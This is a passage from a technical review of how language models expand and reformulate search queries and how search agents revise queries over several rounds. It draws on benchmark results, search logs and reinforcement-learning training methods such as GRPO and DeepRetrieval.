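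ReFormeR uses a new query and its first results to choose a reformulation pattern, then has a language model write a reformulation that follows the pattern. It then appends the reformulation to the original query. Someone checking the agent can see which kind of change it made and could turn off a pattern that causes problems.

The "Clarify subject" pattern might turn the dishwasher query into "slimline freestanding dishwasher, 45 cm wide", which keeps to the request. The "Purpose specification" pattern might add "for a small flat", which the user never mentioned. ReFormeR learns its patterns from rewrites that retrieved better, and adding a condition that most searchers share can improve retrieval on average. The paper presents the patterns as a way to reduce query drift, but its experiments report only relevance scores, with no separate measure of drift.

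Those experiments used BM25 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B. On DL-HARD, ReFormeR raised nDCG@10 from 0.290 to 0.337, ahead of GenQR at 0.313 but slightly behind MUGI at 0.347. Giving MUGI the pattern-based rewrite as input produced the best result, 0.375. On TREC DL 2019, the same combination scored slightly below MUGI alone (0.684 against 0.692). Other systems learn to rewrite through reinforcement learning, which the section on training covers.

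### Ten methods under the same conditions

Most of these papers used their own choice of language model, prompt settings and test collections, and many tested mainly with BM25, so differences in their reported gains may have nothing to do with the methods. In a reproducibility study, Bigdeli and colleagues ran ten methods with the same software and the same 256-token output limit. They tested four language models (GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three retrievers (BM25, BGE and SPLADE++, a version of SPLADE) on nine datasets.

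The ten methods are GenQR, GenQREnsemble, Query2Keyword, MUGI, LameR, CSQE, QA-Expand, and three versions of Query2doc, which use a plain prompt, a prompt with examples, and a prompt with step-by-step reasoning. QA-Expand writes three sub-questions, answers them, and adds the most informative answers to the query. The table gives nDCG@10 on TREC DL 2019 with GPT-4.1 as the rewriter.

| Query | BM25 | SPLADE++ | BGE |
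|---|---|---|---|
| original query | 0.506 | 0.731 | 0.702 |
| GenQR | 0.548 | 0.707 | 0.702 |
| GenQREnsemble | 0.559 | 0.686 | 0.703 |
| Query2Keyword | 0.594 | 0.681 | 0.697 |
| Query2doc, plain prompt | 0.687 | 0.700 | 0.728 |
| Query2doc, with examples | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.727 |
| Query2doc, with reasoning | 0.653 | 0.688 | 0.713 |
| QA-Expand | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.737 |
| MUGI | 0.695 | 0.686 | 0.735 |
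| LameR | 0.637 | 0.684 | 0.703 |
| CSQE | 0.690 | 0.694 | 0.755 |

With BM25, every method beats the original query, and passages help much more than keywords. MUGI gains 0.189. With SPLADE++, the same MUGI queries lose 0.045, and only QA-Expand improves on the original query, by 0.003. With BGE, MUGI gains 0.033 and the keyword methods make almost no difference. This dataset has only 43 queries, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods mean little, but the difference between retrievers is large and also appears on other datasets. On TREC DL 2020, DL-HARD and DBPedia (a set of searches over Wikipedia), all ten methods lowered nDCG@10 with SPLADE++.

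Adding a request for step-by-step reasoning to the Query2doc prompt lowered its score on TREC DL 2019 with all three retrievers, whereas Jagerman and colleagues had found that asking for reasoning worked best. The two studies used different prompts and models. An output limit of 256 tokens also leaves less room for the generated passage if the model uses some of those tokens to reason.

No method was best on every dataset. On COVID, a set of biomedical searches, GenQREnsemble was the best method with BM25 and raised nDCG@10 from 0.595 to 0.753, probably because its ten lists of keywords covered more medical synonyms. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, the best method raised BM25's score only from 0.236 to 0.269. On TREC DL 2019, BM25 with MUGI nearly matched BGE with the original query (0.695 against 0.702), which would suit a developer who wants to avoid building a vector index. But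 on FiQA, BGE scored 0.406 without any expansion, well above BM25's best score.

For most methods, the averages the study prints next to six of the datasets do not match the actual averages of those six, so the scores for individual datasets are safer to use. On DL-HARD, BGE scores 0.178 with the original queries and between 0.357 and 0.414 with expanded ones, which would be the study's largest gain for dense retrieval. But the run with the original queries retrieved only 23.1% of the relevant passages in its top 1,000, compared with 84.3% on TREC DL 2019 with the same retriever and passages. An error in that run seems more likely than a real gain this large.

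The gain on ArguAna, where the task is to find a counterargument, is also doubtful. BM25 scores 0.300 there with the original queries and around 0.40 after most expansions. But Gao and colleagues measured 0.397 for BM25 with the original queries, and most of the improvement disappears against that baseline.

The choice of method affected scores more than the choice of language model. On DL-HARD, the method accounted for 75.7% of the variation in scores and the model for 8.4%. Larger models were not always better, and the ranking of methods could change between models. The rankings for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-nano had a correlation of only 0.345 on DL-HARD, where 1 would mean the same order. A developer who picks a method from a published ranking and then runs it on a cheaper model may not get the best method for that model.

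### Why the gain depends on the retriever

BM25 scores a page only on words that appear in the query, so expanding the query can help it most. If an invented passage adds "slimline" and "dB", shop pages that use those words score higher. The passage also adds "place settings" and "wash", which match nearly every page about dishwashers. BM25 gives such common words little weight, and the copies of the original query reduce their influence further.

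SPLADE++ already adds related words to a query, so adding a passage contributes few useful new words. The retriever also expands the passage's less useful words, so "place settings" might lead to "cutlery" and "plates". On TREC DL 2019, all ten methods helped SPLADE++ find more relevant passages (higher recall@1000), but nine made it worse at ranking the best ones first (lower nDCG@10). This can still be worthwhile if a second model reorders the results before the agent reads them.

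With a dense retriever, every added sentence moves the query's vector. A fluent passage can move it towards real product pages because it resembles them. A list of keywords looks less like any document, which may be why Query2Keyword lowered BGE's score on DBPedia from 0.407 to 0.325, while MUGI raised it to 0.440. Dense retrievers that are already better at matching short queries to their answers gain less from longer queries. Wang and colleagues trained three dense retrievers to work with Query2doc's longer queries. On TREC DL 2019, the weakest improved from 0.647 to 0.687, and the strongest only from 0.743 to 0.749.

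### When expansion makes results worse

Expanding a query from memory relies on the model knowing something about the subject. In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) tested how expansion performs with and without that knowledge. They had the language model answer each query, used the answers to separate the queries it knew about from those it didn't, and compared the effect of expansion on the two groups. On MS MARCO with BM25 and Llama-3-8B, expansion with invented passages raised nDCG@10 by 0.040 when the model knew the answer and lowered it by 0.011 when it didn't. With Contriever, expansion lowered the score for both groups, by 0.082 for familiar queries and 0.141 for unfamiliar ones.

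Most of the harm seems to come from wrong names. An invented answer to a "who" or "what" question often contains a name, and BM25 gives names a lot of weight because they are rare words. Answers to "how" questions seldom need a name, and with BM25 these questions still improved when the model lacked the answer. Suppose the user asks whether a dishwasher released last month is quiet. A model that has no information about it may describe a similar, older machine from the same maker, and the search will return pages about that machine. Abe and colleagues also tested GaQR, which rewords a query without trying to answer it. With BM25 on MS MARCO, it improved results less than invented passages did on familiar queries but did no harm on unfamiliar ones.

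The effect did not appear on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where invented passages gave BM25 a small gain whether or not the model could answer the question. The study's models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, are also old, and current models have far more knowledge. But any model will lack information about products and events that appeared after its training, and people often search for those.

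Ambiguity causes a different problem, because a generated passage usually commits to one meaning. Abe and colleagues tested expansion on AmbigDocs, a set of questions in which one name refers to several people or things, and ranked each name's meanings by Wikipedia page views. Expansion generally helped, or at least did no harm, for documents about the most popular meaning, but it did worse for the rarer ones. For the more ambiguous topics in a set of broad web topics, keyword expansion with BM25 improved the top of the results, raising nDCG@10 by 0.113, but lost much of the range of relevant documents, lowering recall@100 by 0.174.

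The dishwasher request is ambiguous in this way. A "45 cm gap" is most likely the width between two cupboards, but it could be the height under a shelf, where a tabletop machine might fit. Adding "slimline" to the query limits the search to the first reading. The original query allows both, but its results are less precise. Ambiguity is a particular problem for HyDE, because the average of passages about two kinds of machine may not be close to either kind. Gao and colleagues state that the method assumes an unambiguous query.

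Expansion can also make a query worse if it already contains the right words. OpenSearch, an open-source search engine project, evaluated its own agentic search feature with Claude Opus 4.6 as the rewriter. It prompted the model to write a long list of keywords for BM25 and full sentences for a dense retriever. The tests included six sets from BRIGHT, a benchmark in which finding the right document requires reasoning because the question and the document share few words.

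The gains were large on several of these sets. With BM25, nDCG@10 rose from 0.085 to 0.246 on biology questions and from 0.121 to 0.270 on programming questions from Stack Overflow. With the dense retriever, the Stack Overflow score fell slightly, from 0.057 to 0.052. On LeetCode, a set of programming puzzles, expansion lowered both retrievers' scores. Expansion also cut BM25's score from 0.421 to 0.283 on ArguAna and from 0.238 to 0.194 on FiQA. OpenSearch suggests that queries in these sets already use precise terms that match the relevant documents, so extra words only add noise.

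These figures come from the product's makers, and some of the baselines are very weak. The dense retriever scored 0.014 on the biology questions before expansion, so the reported 1,910% improvement is poor evidence of how much a better retriever would gain. The losses show that a 2026 model can still make a good query worse, and they are more informative than the gains because the makers had no reason to look for them.

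### Choosing a method

The table gives a starting point for each situation. The advice on names and ambiguity applies whichever retriever the agent uses.

| Situation | What to try first |
|---|---|
| BM25, with a short query in everyday words | the original query, repeated, with an invented passage (Query2doc or MUGI) |
| BM25, in a field with many synonyms, such as medicine | several lists of keywords (GenQREnsemble) |
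| SPLADE++ or a similar retriever | the original query; add text only if a second model reorders the results |
| Dense retriever | the original query with a fluent passage, not a list of keywords |
| A product, person or event the model may not know | rewording without new names, or text from the first results (CSQE) |
| A request with two plausible readings | one query for each reading |
| A model number, error message or other exact term | the original query, unchanged |

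The choice between similar methods may depend on how much time and computation they need. Query2doc needs one call to a language model, while MUGI needs five. LameR and CSQE need an extra search first. When Wang and colleagues measured Query2doc in 2023, the call took more than two seconds, and the longer query raised BM25's own search time from 16 to 177 milliseconds. An agent that sends dozens of queries for one request incurs this delay for each one.

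All of these studies used retrievers that the researchers ran themselves, but an agent often sends its queries to a commercial search engine that doesn't disclose how it ranks pages. In that case, the short query "quiet freestanding dishwasher 45 cm under €500" is a sensible default. A developer can run a sample of requests with and without expansion, grade how well each set of results meets the requests, and use expansion only for the kinds of request where it improves the results.

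## How agents revise their queries over several searches

Even a well-expanded query may not find everything the user needs. For example, a dishwasher's price, exact width and measured noise level may not all appear on one page. Agents therefore search in rounds, reading what one query returned, working out what is missing and writing the next query. Each new query can fill a gap, but it can also leave out part of the user's request.

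### The search loop

Many search agents alternate between writing out their reasoning and taking an action, a pattern known as ReAct. Liu and colleagues, who ran six agents of this kind on BrowseComp-Plus, write the information available to an agent at step t as

hₜ = (q, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

where q is the question, each τ is a piece of the agent's reasoning, each a is an action and each o is what the action returned. An action is either a call to a tool or the final answer. The agents had a search tool, which returned the opening text of five documents, and a visit tool, which opened a whole document. They used the visit tool sparingly. Depending on the agent, the median question took 14 to 33 searches but only one to three visits, so most new queries were based on opening extracts.

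The user's question stays at the start of the history, so the agent can compare each new query with it, but nothing in the loop forces it to do so.

For the dishwasher request, the agent first decides whether to search. It should, because prices and models change. The table shows how it might then reach an answer in four queries. The machine and the results are invented.

| Query | What the results provide | What is still missing |
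|---|---|---|
| quiet freestanding dishwasher 45 cm under €500 | three machines of the right type, size and price, all described as "quiet" | noise levels |
| slimline freestanding dishwasher noise level 44 dB | a test that measured one of the three, Model A, at 44 dB | the exact width, and any space needed at the sides |
| Model A installation manual dimensions | a width of 44.8 cm, with no extra space needed | today's price |
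| Model A price in stock | €449 at two shops | nothing |

Only the first query includes all four constraints, and the last includes only price. This does no harm, because Model A has already met the other three by then.

The loop can also go wrong even when every query looks sensible. If the agent's second query were "quietest dishwasher 44 dB", the results would mostly be full-width machines. The agent might pick one, look up its dimensions and price, and end up with precise information about a machine that doesn't fit the gap. The agent can also narrow its search too early. If it searches only for Model A after the first round, it won't find a quieter machine at the same price.

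Some of these searches can run in parallel. Once the agent has found Model A's name, it could send the queries about the manual and price together. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the model GLM 5.1 sent an average of 1.87 queries per round and took 10.6 rounds per question. The model gpt-oss-120b sent one query per round and took 31.8 rounds, although it sent only 1.6 times as many queries in total. The drawback of sending queries together is that they can't use each other's results. If the agent has misread the request, the whole batch may repeat the mistake.

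The dishwasher agent stops when it has a source for every constraint. It could also stop earlier to ask the user how quiet the machine must be, for example. Other searches end because they reach a limit. Liu and colleagues allowed 128 turns and 150 minutes per question. Tongyi DeepResearch, one of the agents they tested, ended 38.0% of its runs without an answer, mostly because its history had grown longer than the model could take in.

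### Searches in donated chats

Companies rarely publish the searches their assistants run, but European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Amani and colleagues recruited 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek who requested and donated their chat histories. The 171,264 donated conversations include 42,273 ChatGPT replies that involved a web search, and between 1,696 and 3,004 such replies from each of the other assistants.

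Grok sent an average of 4.55 queries per prompt, ChatGPT 3.07, DeepSeek 2.63 and Claude 1.80. These averages cover only the replies for which the export included search queries, about 15,700 of them for ChatGPT. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once, while Claude sent one at a time and read the results before writing another.

The researchers also sent 1,000 of the donated ChatGPT prompts to one recent model from each company through its API, without the chat product. Only OpenAI's model sent queries in parallel in this test. Whether an agent searches in parallel therefore seems to depend at least partly on the instructions and software that a product adds to its model.

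The decision to search varied even more. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. To separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model, Amani and colleagues swapped the search instructions of three OpenAI models, which others had extracted and published. The o4-mini model searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat rose only from 140 to 169 with o4-mini's instructions, so the model mattered more than the instructions. GPT-5.3-chat's instructions list product searches and price look-ups among the reasons to search, which would cover the dishwasher example.

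#### Where the words in a query come from

The agents' queries were much shorter than the prompts, but longer than the two to four terms people typically type. In the first round, about 30% of a query's terms came from the user's latest message and about 80% from the conversation history, with some terms appearing in both. An agent searching for a dishwasher may therefore include a budget the user mentioned ten messages earlier. This helps if the budget still applies, but skews the results if it was for a fridge.

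The study's main text says that in later rounds, queries increasingly take in words from earlier search results. But the appendix, which breaks the data down by assistant, shows that only Grok drew substantially on the results. On ChatGPT and Claude, the conversation remained the main source of new words even in later rounds, and search results contributed very little. The breakdown omits DeepSeek because its exports did not include the text of the queries. Even when a new word appears in the results, the model may have already learned it in training, and the data cannot show which source the agent drew on.

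#### More specific queries

Queries became more specific from round to round. A language model gave each query three ratings from 1 to 5, for how precisely it specified a time, a place and a named thing. For named things, "laptop" would get a 1, a named brand a 3 and an exact model number a 5. The study counted how often a query scored higher than the one before it. It grouped lower scores with unchanged ones, so the measure cannot show how often agents broadened a search.

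A more specific query is not necessarily closer to the user's request. The judge is instructed to ignore numbers when rating named things, so adding "45 cm" and "under €500" to a query would not raise its score on any of the three scales. Replacing "quiet 45 cm dishwasher" with the name of a full-width machine would raise the score from 2 to 4, even though that machine is wider than 45 cm.

Amani and colleagues also had a language model classify revisions as rewriting (making the query clearer), expansion (adding details), a mixture of the two, or neither. They don't report how common each type was. An example in their instructions to the model illustrates how easily a judge can mistake an invented constraint for an improvement. The user asks for the best laptops for programming, and a later query asks for lightweight laptops for programming students. They label this as expansion that specifies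 the need better, although the user mentioned neither weight nor studying.

#### Whether searching improved the answers

Whenever a model chose to search, the researchers also generated an answer to the same prompt with search switched off. A language model scored both answers from 1 to 5. Each table cell gives the average score without search, then with it.

| Model | Prompts searched for, out of 1,000 | Factuality | Completeness | Relevance |
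|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81, 3.50 | 2.56, 3.52 | 3.26, 4.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41, 3.29 | 3.30, 3.47 | 3.85, 3.72 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30, 3.81 | 3.57, 4.13 | 4.18, 4.24 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50, 3.13 | 2.91, 3.50 | 3.48, 3.74 |

Search clearly helped three of the models. For Claude, completeness rose while factuality and relevance fell slightly. The relevance score also penalises unnecessary detail, so it may have fallen because the answers were longer rather than because the queries missed the point. The rows can't be used to rank the models because each covers a different set of prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched for only 140 prompts, perhaps those where searching would help most.

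The scores are rough. On a sample of 30 answers, the judge's factuality score was within one point of the median human score only 67% of the time. The three human annotators usually came within a point of each other, but their agreement was close to zero after correcting for chance. So the large gains for GPT-5.3-chat are more convincing than the small changes for Claude.

### Four moves in a search log

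Ning and colleagues analysed a far larger log from DeepResearchGym, a search service that outside developers connect to their own agents. The log covers 14.44 million requests from 558 internet addresses between June and December 2025. The service searches fixed copies of the web with a dense retriever.

The log does not mark where one task ends and the next begins. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether two queries from the same address belonged to the same task, and started a new session after any gap of more than ten minutes. This produced 3.97 million sessions, nearly half of which had only one query. About 90% of the others had ten queries or fewer.

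A language model then classified each of about 339,000 pairs of consecutive queries as one of four moves. The table shows an example of each move from the log and the average share of documents that the two queries' results had in common.

| Move | Share of pairs | Example | Shared results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration: a related aspect of the topic | 37% | "Headquarters of Oberoi Hotels", then "Parent company of Oberoi Hotels" | 7% |
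| Repetition: the same query in other words, or unchanged | 32% | "Handi-Snacks parent company", then "Who owns Handi-Snacks?" | 78% |
| Specialisation: a narrower query | 22% | "Recent climate data Durban", then "Average temperature in Durban 2025" | 23% |
| Generalisation: a broader query | 9% | "Key events that ended Hitler's dictatorship", then "Hitler's dictatorship" | 23% |

Repetition was most common in fact-finding sessions, which made up 89% of labelled sessions. By the ninth step, it accounted for 43% of moves in these sessions. In sessions that called for comparison or analysis, 18% of all moves were repetitions and 48% were exploration. Repeating a query usually adds little with a dense retriever, because a paraphrase gets a similar vector and so returns mostly the same documents. But it is unclear from the log whether the agent was stuck or was deliberately checking an answer.

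Agents seldom broadened a query, and when they did, the next query was narrower nearly half the time. In one session, an agent searched for Napoleon's campaigns in general, then for Italy in 1796, then used a broader query again before searching for the Egyptian expedition. An agent that has settled on the wrong dishwasher needs to broaden its query in the same way, by dropping the model's name and going back to "freestanding dishwasher 45 cm".

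#### How many new words come from earlier results

Ning and colleagues also measured how often the new words in a query had already appeared in search results. Their context-driven term adoption rate is

CTAR = |N ∩ C| / |N|,

where N is the set of words in the new query that were not in the previous one, and C is the set of words in the documents returned so far. The measure ignores common words such as "the" and counts only exact matches.

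In the four-query example, the second query adds "slimline", "noise", "level", "44" and "dB". If the first results contained "slimline", "noise" and "level" but not "44" or "dB", the rate would be 3/5, or 60%. In the log, the rate averaged 54% when C covered all earlier results and 49% when it covered only the most recent ones. The rate was highest for specialisation, at 78%, and lowest for repetition, at 21%.

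The low figure for repetition comes partly from the definition. When a query adds no new words, the rate is set to 0, so every exact repeat lowers the average. The high figure for specialisation is also hard to interpret, because some words in a long document will match by chance. The researchers had to run the queries again to obtain the documents, and they don't know how much of them each agent read.

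Even when an agent takes a word from a result, it may take the wrong one. "Slimline" and "for small flat" would both raise the rate of words taken from results if they appeared on a page the first query returned, although the user never mentioned a small flat. Query drift in older query-expansion systems began the same way.

### Sharper queries and frequent repeats

Amani and colleagues found that queries became steadily more specific, while Ning and colleagues found that nearly a third of revisions changed almost nothing. These findings are compatible because the studies covered different users and tools and measured different things.

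The donated chats come from people using four finished products, each with its own search engine. The DeepResearchGym requests come from programs of unknown design, some of which may be experiments. Nine in ten of the labelled sessions were searches for facts. The service's collection is also fixed and may lack the page an agent needs, and rewording the query won't help if the page isn't there.

The measures would give different results even for the same searches. If 40% of revisions added a date, a place or a name, the average query would become more specific, even if the other 60% were near-repeats. A single revision could also count as both more specific and a repetition. Changing "latest slimline dishwashers" to "slimline dishwashers October 2026" raises the score for time, but a judge might reasonably call it a repetition.

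Parallel searches add to the difference. The donated chats separate queries that an agent sent together from those it wrote after reading results. The DeepResearchGym analysis orders all queries in a session by time and treats each consecutive pair as a revision. More than half of the gaps between requests were ten seconds or less. If an agent sent three versions of a query at once, the analysis would record two repetitions, although the agent had revised nothing.

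A more serious limit is that the DeepResearchGym log contains no user requests, so the study can show how agents change their queries but not whether the queries kept the user's intent. A language model inferred the study's intent labels (looking for a fact, asking how to do something, or asking for analysis) from the queries themselves. If an agent dropped the 45 cm gap before its first query, the rest of the session could still look like an orderly specialisation.

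The donated chats include the users' prompts, so they could be used to test whether an agent's searches preserved the user's request. The test would start with each constraint in the prompt and check whether the agent's queries, or the pages it read, covered it. Amani and colleagues worked in the other direction, starting with the words in a query and tracing where they came from.

### How agents differ from people

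*A Picture of Agentic Search* compares agents' revisions with those of people. The study recorded two open-source systems, Search-R1 and AutoRefine, working through about 205,000 questions from three existing collections. The systems used language models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The recordings, published as the Agentic Search Queryset (ASQ), include each query, the documents it returned and the agent's reasoning.

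The researchers classified each query by whether it added words to the previous query, removed words from it, repeated it exactly, returned to a query from further back, or changed in some other way. They calculated how likely each type was to follow every other type, and compared the results with figures from a 2006 study of people's web searches.

Agents were more likely than people to return to an older query. They often alternated between a substantially different query and one they had already tried, and they added or removed words mainly in the first few rounds. Exact repeats of the previous query began around the third round, probably when an agent had no new queries left to try. People usually give up after two or three reformulations, according to earlier work that the study cites, while one agent made 186 searches for a single question.

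The agent that did this used a 3-billion-parameter model and averaged only about half a search per question on the same collection, because it answered most questions without searching. A few very long loops can go unnoticed in an average, so a developer should look at the longest runs separately.

The agents can be compared only loosely with people. In the 2006 data, a repeated query usually meant that someone had clicked through to more results. One session could also mix several unrelated tasks, while each agent's run covered one question. Comparing the agents across set-ups is more reliable, and their revisions followed nearly the same pattern when the researchers added a second model to reorder the BM25 results. This suggests that the agents returned to old queries mostly because of their training, not because of poor results.

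### When another search adds little

Larger agents also keep getting documents they have already seen. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,482 trajectories from Tongyi DeepResearch, which received ten results for each query. All ten were new in the first search, but on average only 7.6 were new in the second, 6.6 in the third, and 3.9 from the eighth onward.

An agent's later queries can bring back pages it has already checked. One question asks about a basketball player from the 1996 draft who later returned to his first team and won two consecutive awards as most valuable player. The agent checks Kobe Bryant and then Allen Iverson, who each won the award only once. Its third query adds "point guard" but still contains "1996 NBA draft" and "MVP". The pages about Bryant and Iverson match those words well, so they return to the top of the results, above the page about the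 right player. In the recorded trajectories, 55% of the documents the agent had opened came up again in a later search, and 44% of these reappearances were in first place.

A search result that appears again can still be useful. In a separate set of runs, Chen, Wang and colleagues removed documents from the main results once the agent had seen them, but listed their titles separately when they matched again. About 27% of the useful visits in these runs were to documents that an earlier search had returned but the agent had not opened then. A page about the narrow dishwasher's dimensions may seem unimportant until the agent has chosen that machine. Listing old results separately is therefore safer than hiding them.

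Liu and colleagues tested six agents, and the results show that a long search may achieve little. The table gives each agent's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus and its median effort per question.

| Agent | Correct answers | Searches per question | Final length of the history, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 33 | 86,000 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 30 | 84,000 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 19 | 66,000 |
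| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 72,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 68,000 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 52,000 |

The most accurate agent searched least, but stronger models may need fewer searches for the same question, so making gpt-oss-120b search less wouldn't necessarily improve it. Runs tended to find their evidence early. Those that ended in a correct answer usually stopped soon afterwards, while unsuccessful ones continued for much longer without finding the remaining evidence.

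Liu and colleagues estimate from the complete runs that a limit of 20 searches would have preserved at most 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers, and a limit of 40 at most 97% to nearly 100%. These figures are upper bounds because they assume that an agent forced to stop would give the same answer it gave after searching further. Developers can use them to weigh the cost of more searches against the correct answers a limit would lose.

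The best agents in the study sent far fewer redundant queries. Some of them tried many different angles, while others settled on a candidate and checked it, and neither approach was clearly better. Liu and colleagues recommend that weaker agents write better queries rather than search more, by trying a new angle after a failed guess instead of rewording the same query.

To act on this advice, an agent needs to notice when it is repeating itself. Checking for identical queries would miss too much, because exact repeats were uncommon in the ASQ recordings even though queries written for the same question shared between 35% and 83% of their words on average, depending on the collection. Counting the new documents each search returns is a more direct check. If two searches in a row return almost nothing new, the agent could go back to the user's request, list the constraints that still have no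 source, and write its next query for one of those. For the dishwasher, the agent might find that three searches about noise had produced nothing on width. Ning and colleagues also suggest that repetition could prompt a change of strategy, though they did not test whether this would improve the answers.

Changing the retriever can help too. An ordinary retriever receives only the agent's latest query. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained one, called ITER, that also receives the main question, the agent's latest reasoning and its previous queries. They trained it to favour useful new documents over useful ones the agent had already read. With ITER, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch answered 78.7% of InfoSeek-Eval questions correctly, compared with 72.0% with a retriever trained on the same examples but given only the latest query. On BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy rose from 45.3% to 49.2%, a difference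 that was not statistically significant. Adding the text of documents the agent had already read to the retriever's input made the results worse.

This arrangement gives the retriever constraints that the agent left out of its latest query. If the agent searched for "quietest dishwasher 44 dB", the main question would still mention the 45 cm gap. The retriever might not give the gap enough weight, since it compresses everything into one vector. The arrangement also requires a retriever that accepts the added context. With a search engine that accepts only a short query, the agent has to put the width in the query or check it on every page.

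## How to train an agent to write better queries

Better instructions can sometimes stop an agent from repeating a query or dropping a width limit, but they don't change the underlying language model, as training does. A developer could train the model to imitate good queries, but somebody has to write those queries first, and even an expert may not know which wording suits a particular search engine. In reinforcement learning, the model tries its own queries instead. Each attempt gets a reward, which is a number that training is meant to increase.

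The reward determines which queries the model learns to write. It can depend on the retrieval score of a query's results, on whether the agent's final answer is correct, or on the evidence that each search finds.

### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several rewrites of one request, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. The system runs each rewrite on the retriever.
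3. It scores each set of results, for example with nDCG.
4. It adjusts the model so that high-scoring rewrites become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Requests differ in difficulty, so an nDCG of 0.66 may be excellent for one and poor for another. A common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) therefore compares each rewrite with the others for the same request. Tu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, write the resulting "advantage" of rewrite i as

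Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / sd(r₁, …, rₙ),

where r₁ to rₙ are the rewards of the n rewrites in the group and sd is their standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four queries for the dishwasher request, and the reward is nDCG.

| Rewrite | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| slimline freestanding dishwasher low noise under €500 | 0.66 | +0.41 |
| narrow quiet dishwasher 45 cm freestanding, max €500 | 0.66 | +0.41 |
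| quiet dishwasher under €500 | 0.43 | −1.70 |
| quiet freestanding dishwasher 45 cm under €500 for small flat | 0.71 | +0.87 |

The mean is 0.615 and the population standard deviation (which divides by four, not three) is 0.109. For "quiet dishwasher under €500", the advantage is (0.43 − 0.615) / 0.109 = −1.70, so training makes this query much less likely. The developer wants this because the query omits two of the user's constraints.

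Training reinforces the query with "for small flat" most strongly, although the user never mentioned a flat. GRPO applies the same advantage to every word of a rewrite, so "small flat" gets as much credit as "freestanding". Over many requests, training can separate the two. Guessing about the user's home should become less common if it usually lowers the score, but it will probably persist if it usually raises the score, whether or not the guesses are right.

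If all four rewrites earned the same reward, none would have an advantage and the model would learn nothing from the request. This happens when a request is so hard that every rewrite scores 0. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the differences between rewards. If the four rewards were ten times closer together, the advantages would be the same, so a trivial difference in one group can count as much as a large one in another.

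Training also limits how much one round can change the model. With a 20% limit, for example, a positive advantage stops affecting a word once the model is 20% more likely to write it than when it produced the sample.

An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a second model called the critic to predict the reward, so it doesn't need a group of rewrites. It bases the advantage on how far the actual reward exceeds the critic's prediction.

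### DeepRetrieval

Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepRetrieval*, used PPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write queries without showing it any examples of good ones. Their reward is

r(q, q′) = Metric(R, I) + format(q′),

where q is the original query, q′ is the rewrite, R is the set of results for q′, and I is the information available about what the search should find. The metric depends on the task and can be recall or nDCG. The format term rewards output in the required structure.

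Training raises the average of this reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model:

r(q, q′) − β · log[π(q′ | q) / π₀(q′ | q)].

Here π is the probability that the model in training writes q′, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model would have written it. Jiang and colleagues set β to 0.001. If training has made a query 1,000 times more likely, the logarithm is 6.9 and the penalty is about 0.007, which is very small compared with a reward that can reach 5 in some of their tasks. The penalty helps keep training stable, but it doesn't measure whether a query covers the request, so a fluent query that omits the 45 cm limit could get as small a penalty as one that includes it.

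#### Results on PubMed

The largest gains came from searches of PubMed, a database of medical publications. Each request described a medical question in four parts: the patients, the treatment, what to compare it with, and the outcome. The model turned this into a query with "and", "or" and brackets, and the system ran it on the live search engine. The correct documents were the studies that a published systematic review of the question had cited. The score was recall@3000, the share of those studies that appeared in the first 3,000 results. A second test used ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of clinical trials.

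For these tasks, the reward rose in steps with recall. A query earned 5 for a recall of at least 70%, 4 for 50%, 3 for 40% and 1 for 30%, with small amounts for lower recall and −3.5 below 5%. Raising recall from 39% to 40% tripled the reward, while raising it from 70% to 95% added nothing.

| Source of the query | Recall, PubMed | Recall, ClinicalTrials.gov |
|---|---|---|
| original query | 10.4% | 18.0% |
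| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 6.6% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.6% | 16.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.9% | 18.3% |
| LEADS | 24.7% | 32.1% |
| DeepRetrieval without reasoning | 51.9% | 53.3% |
| DeepRetrieval | 65.1% | 63.2% |

LEADS, an earlier 7-billion-parameter model partly by the same researchers, learned to imitate queries from GPT-4o and human annotators. DeepRetrieval found more than twice as many of the PubMed studies with a smaller model, which suggests that practice on the real search engine taught it things the example queries did not contain.

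Some of the gain comes from a weak starting point, because the original query is a description of a medical question rather than a PubMed search. In one example about the drug desmopressin, joining the description's four parts with "or" found none of the 27 target studies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's query found 20. Much of what DeepRetrieval learned may therefore be PubMed's query syntax, which a medical librarian already knows. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also old models, and neither was trained specifically for this task.

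#### Training without reasoning

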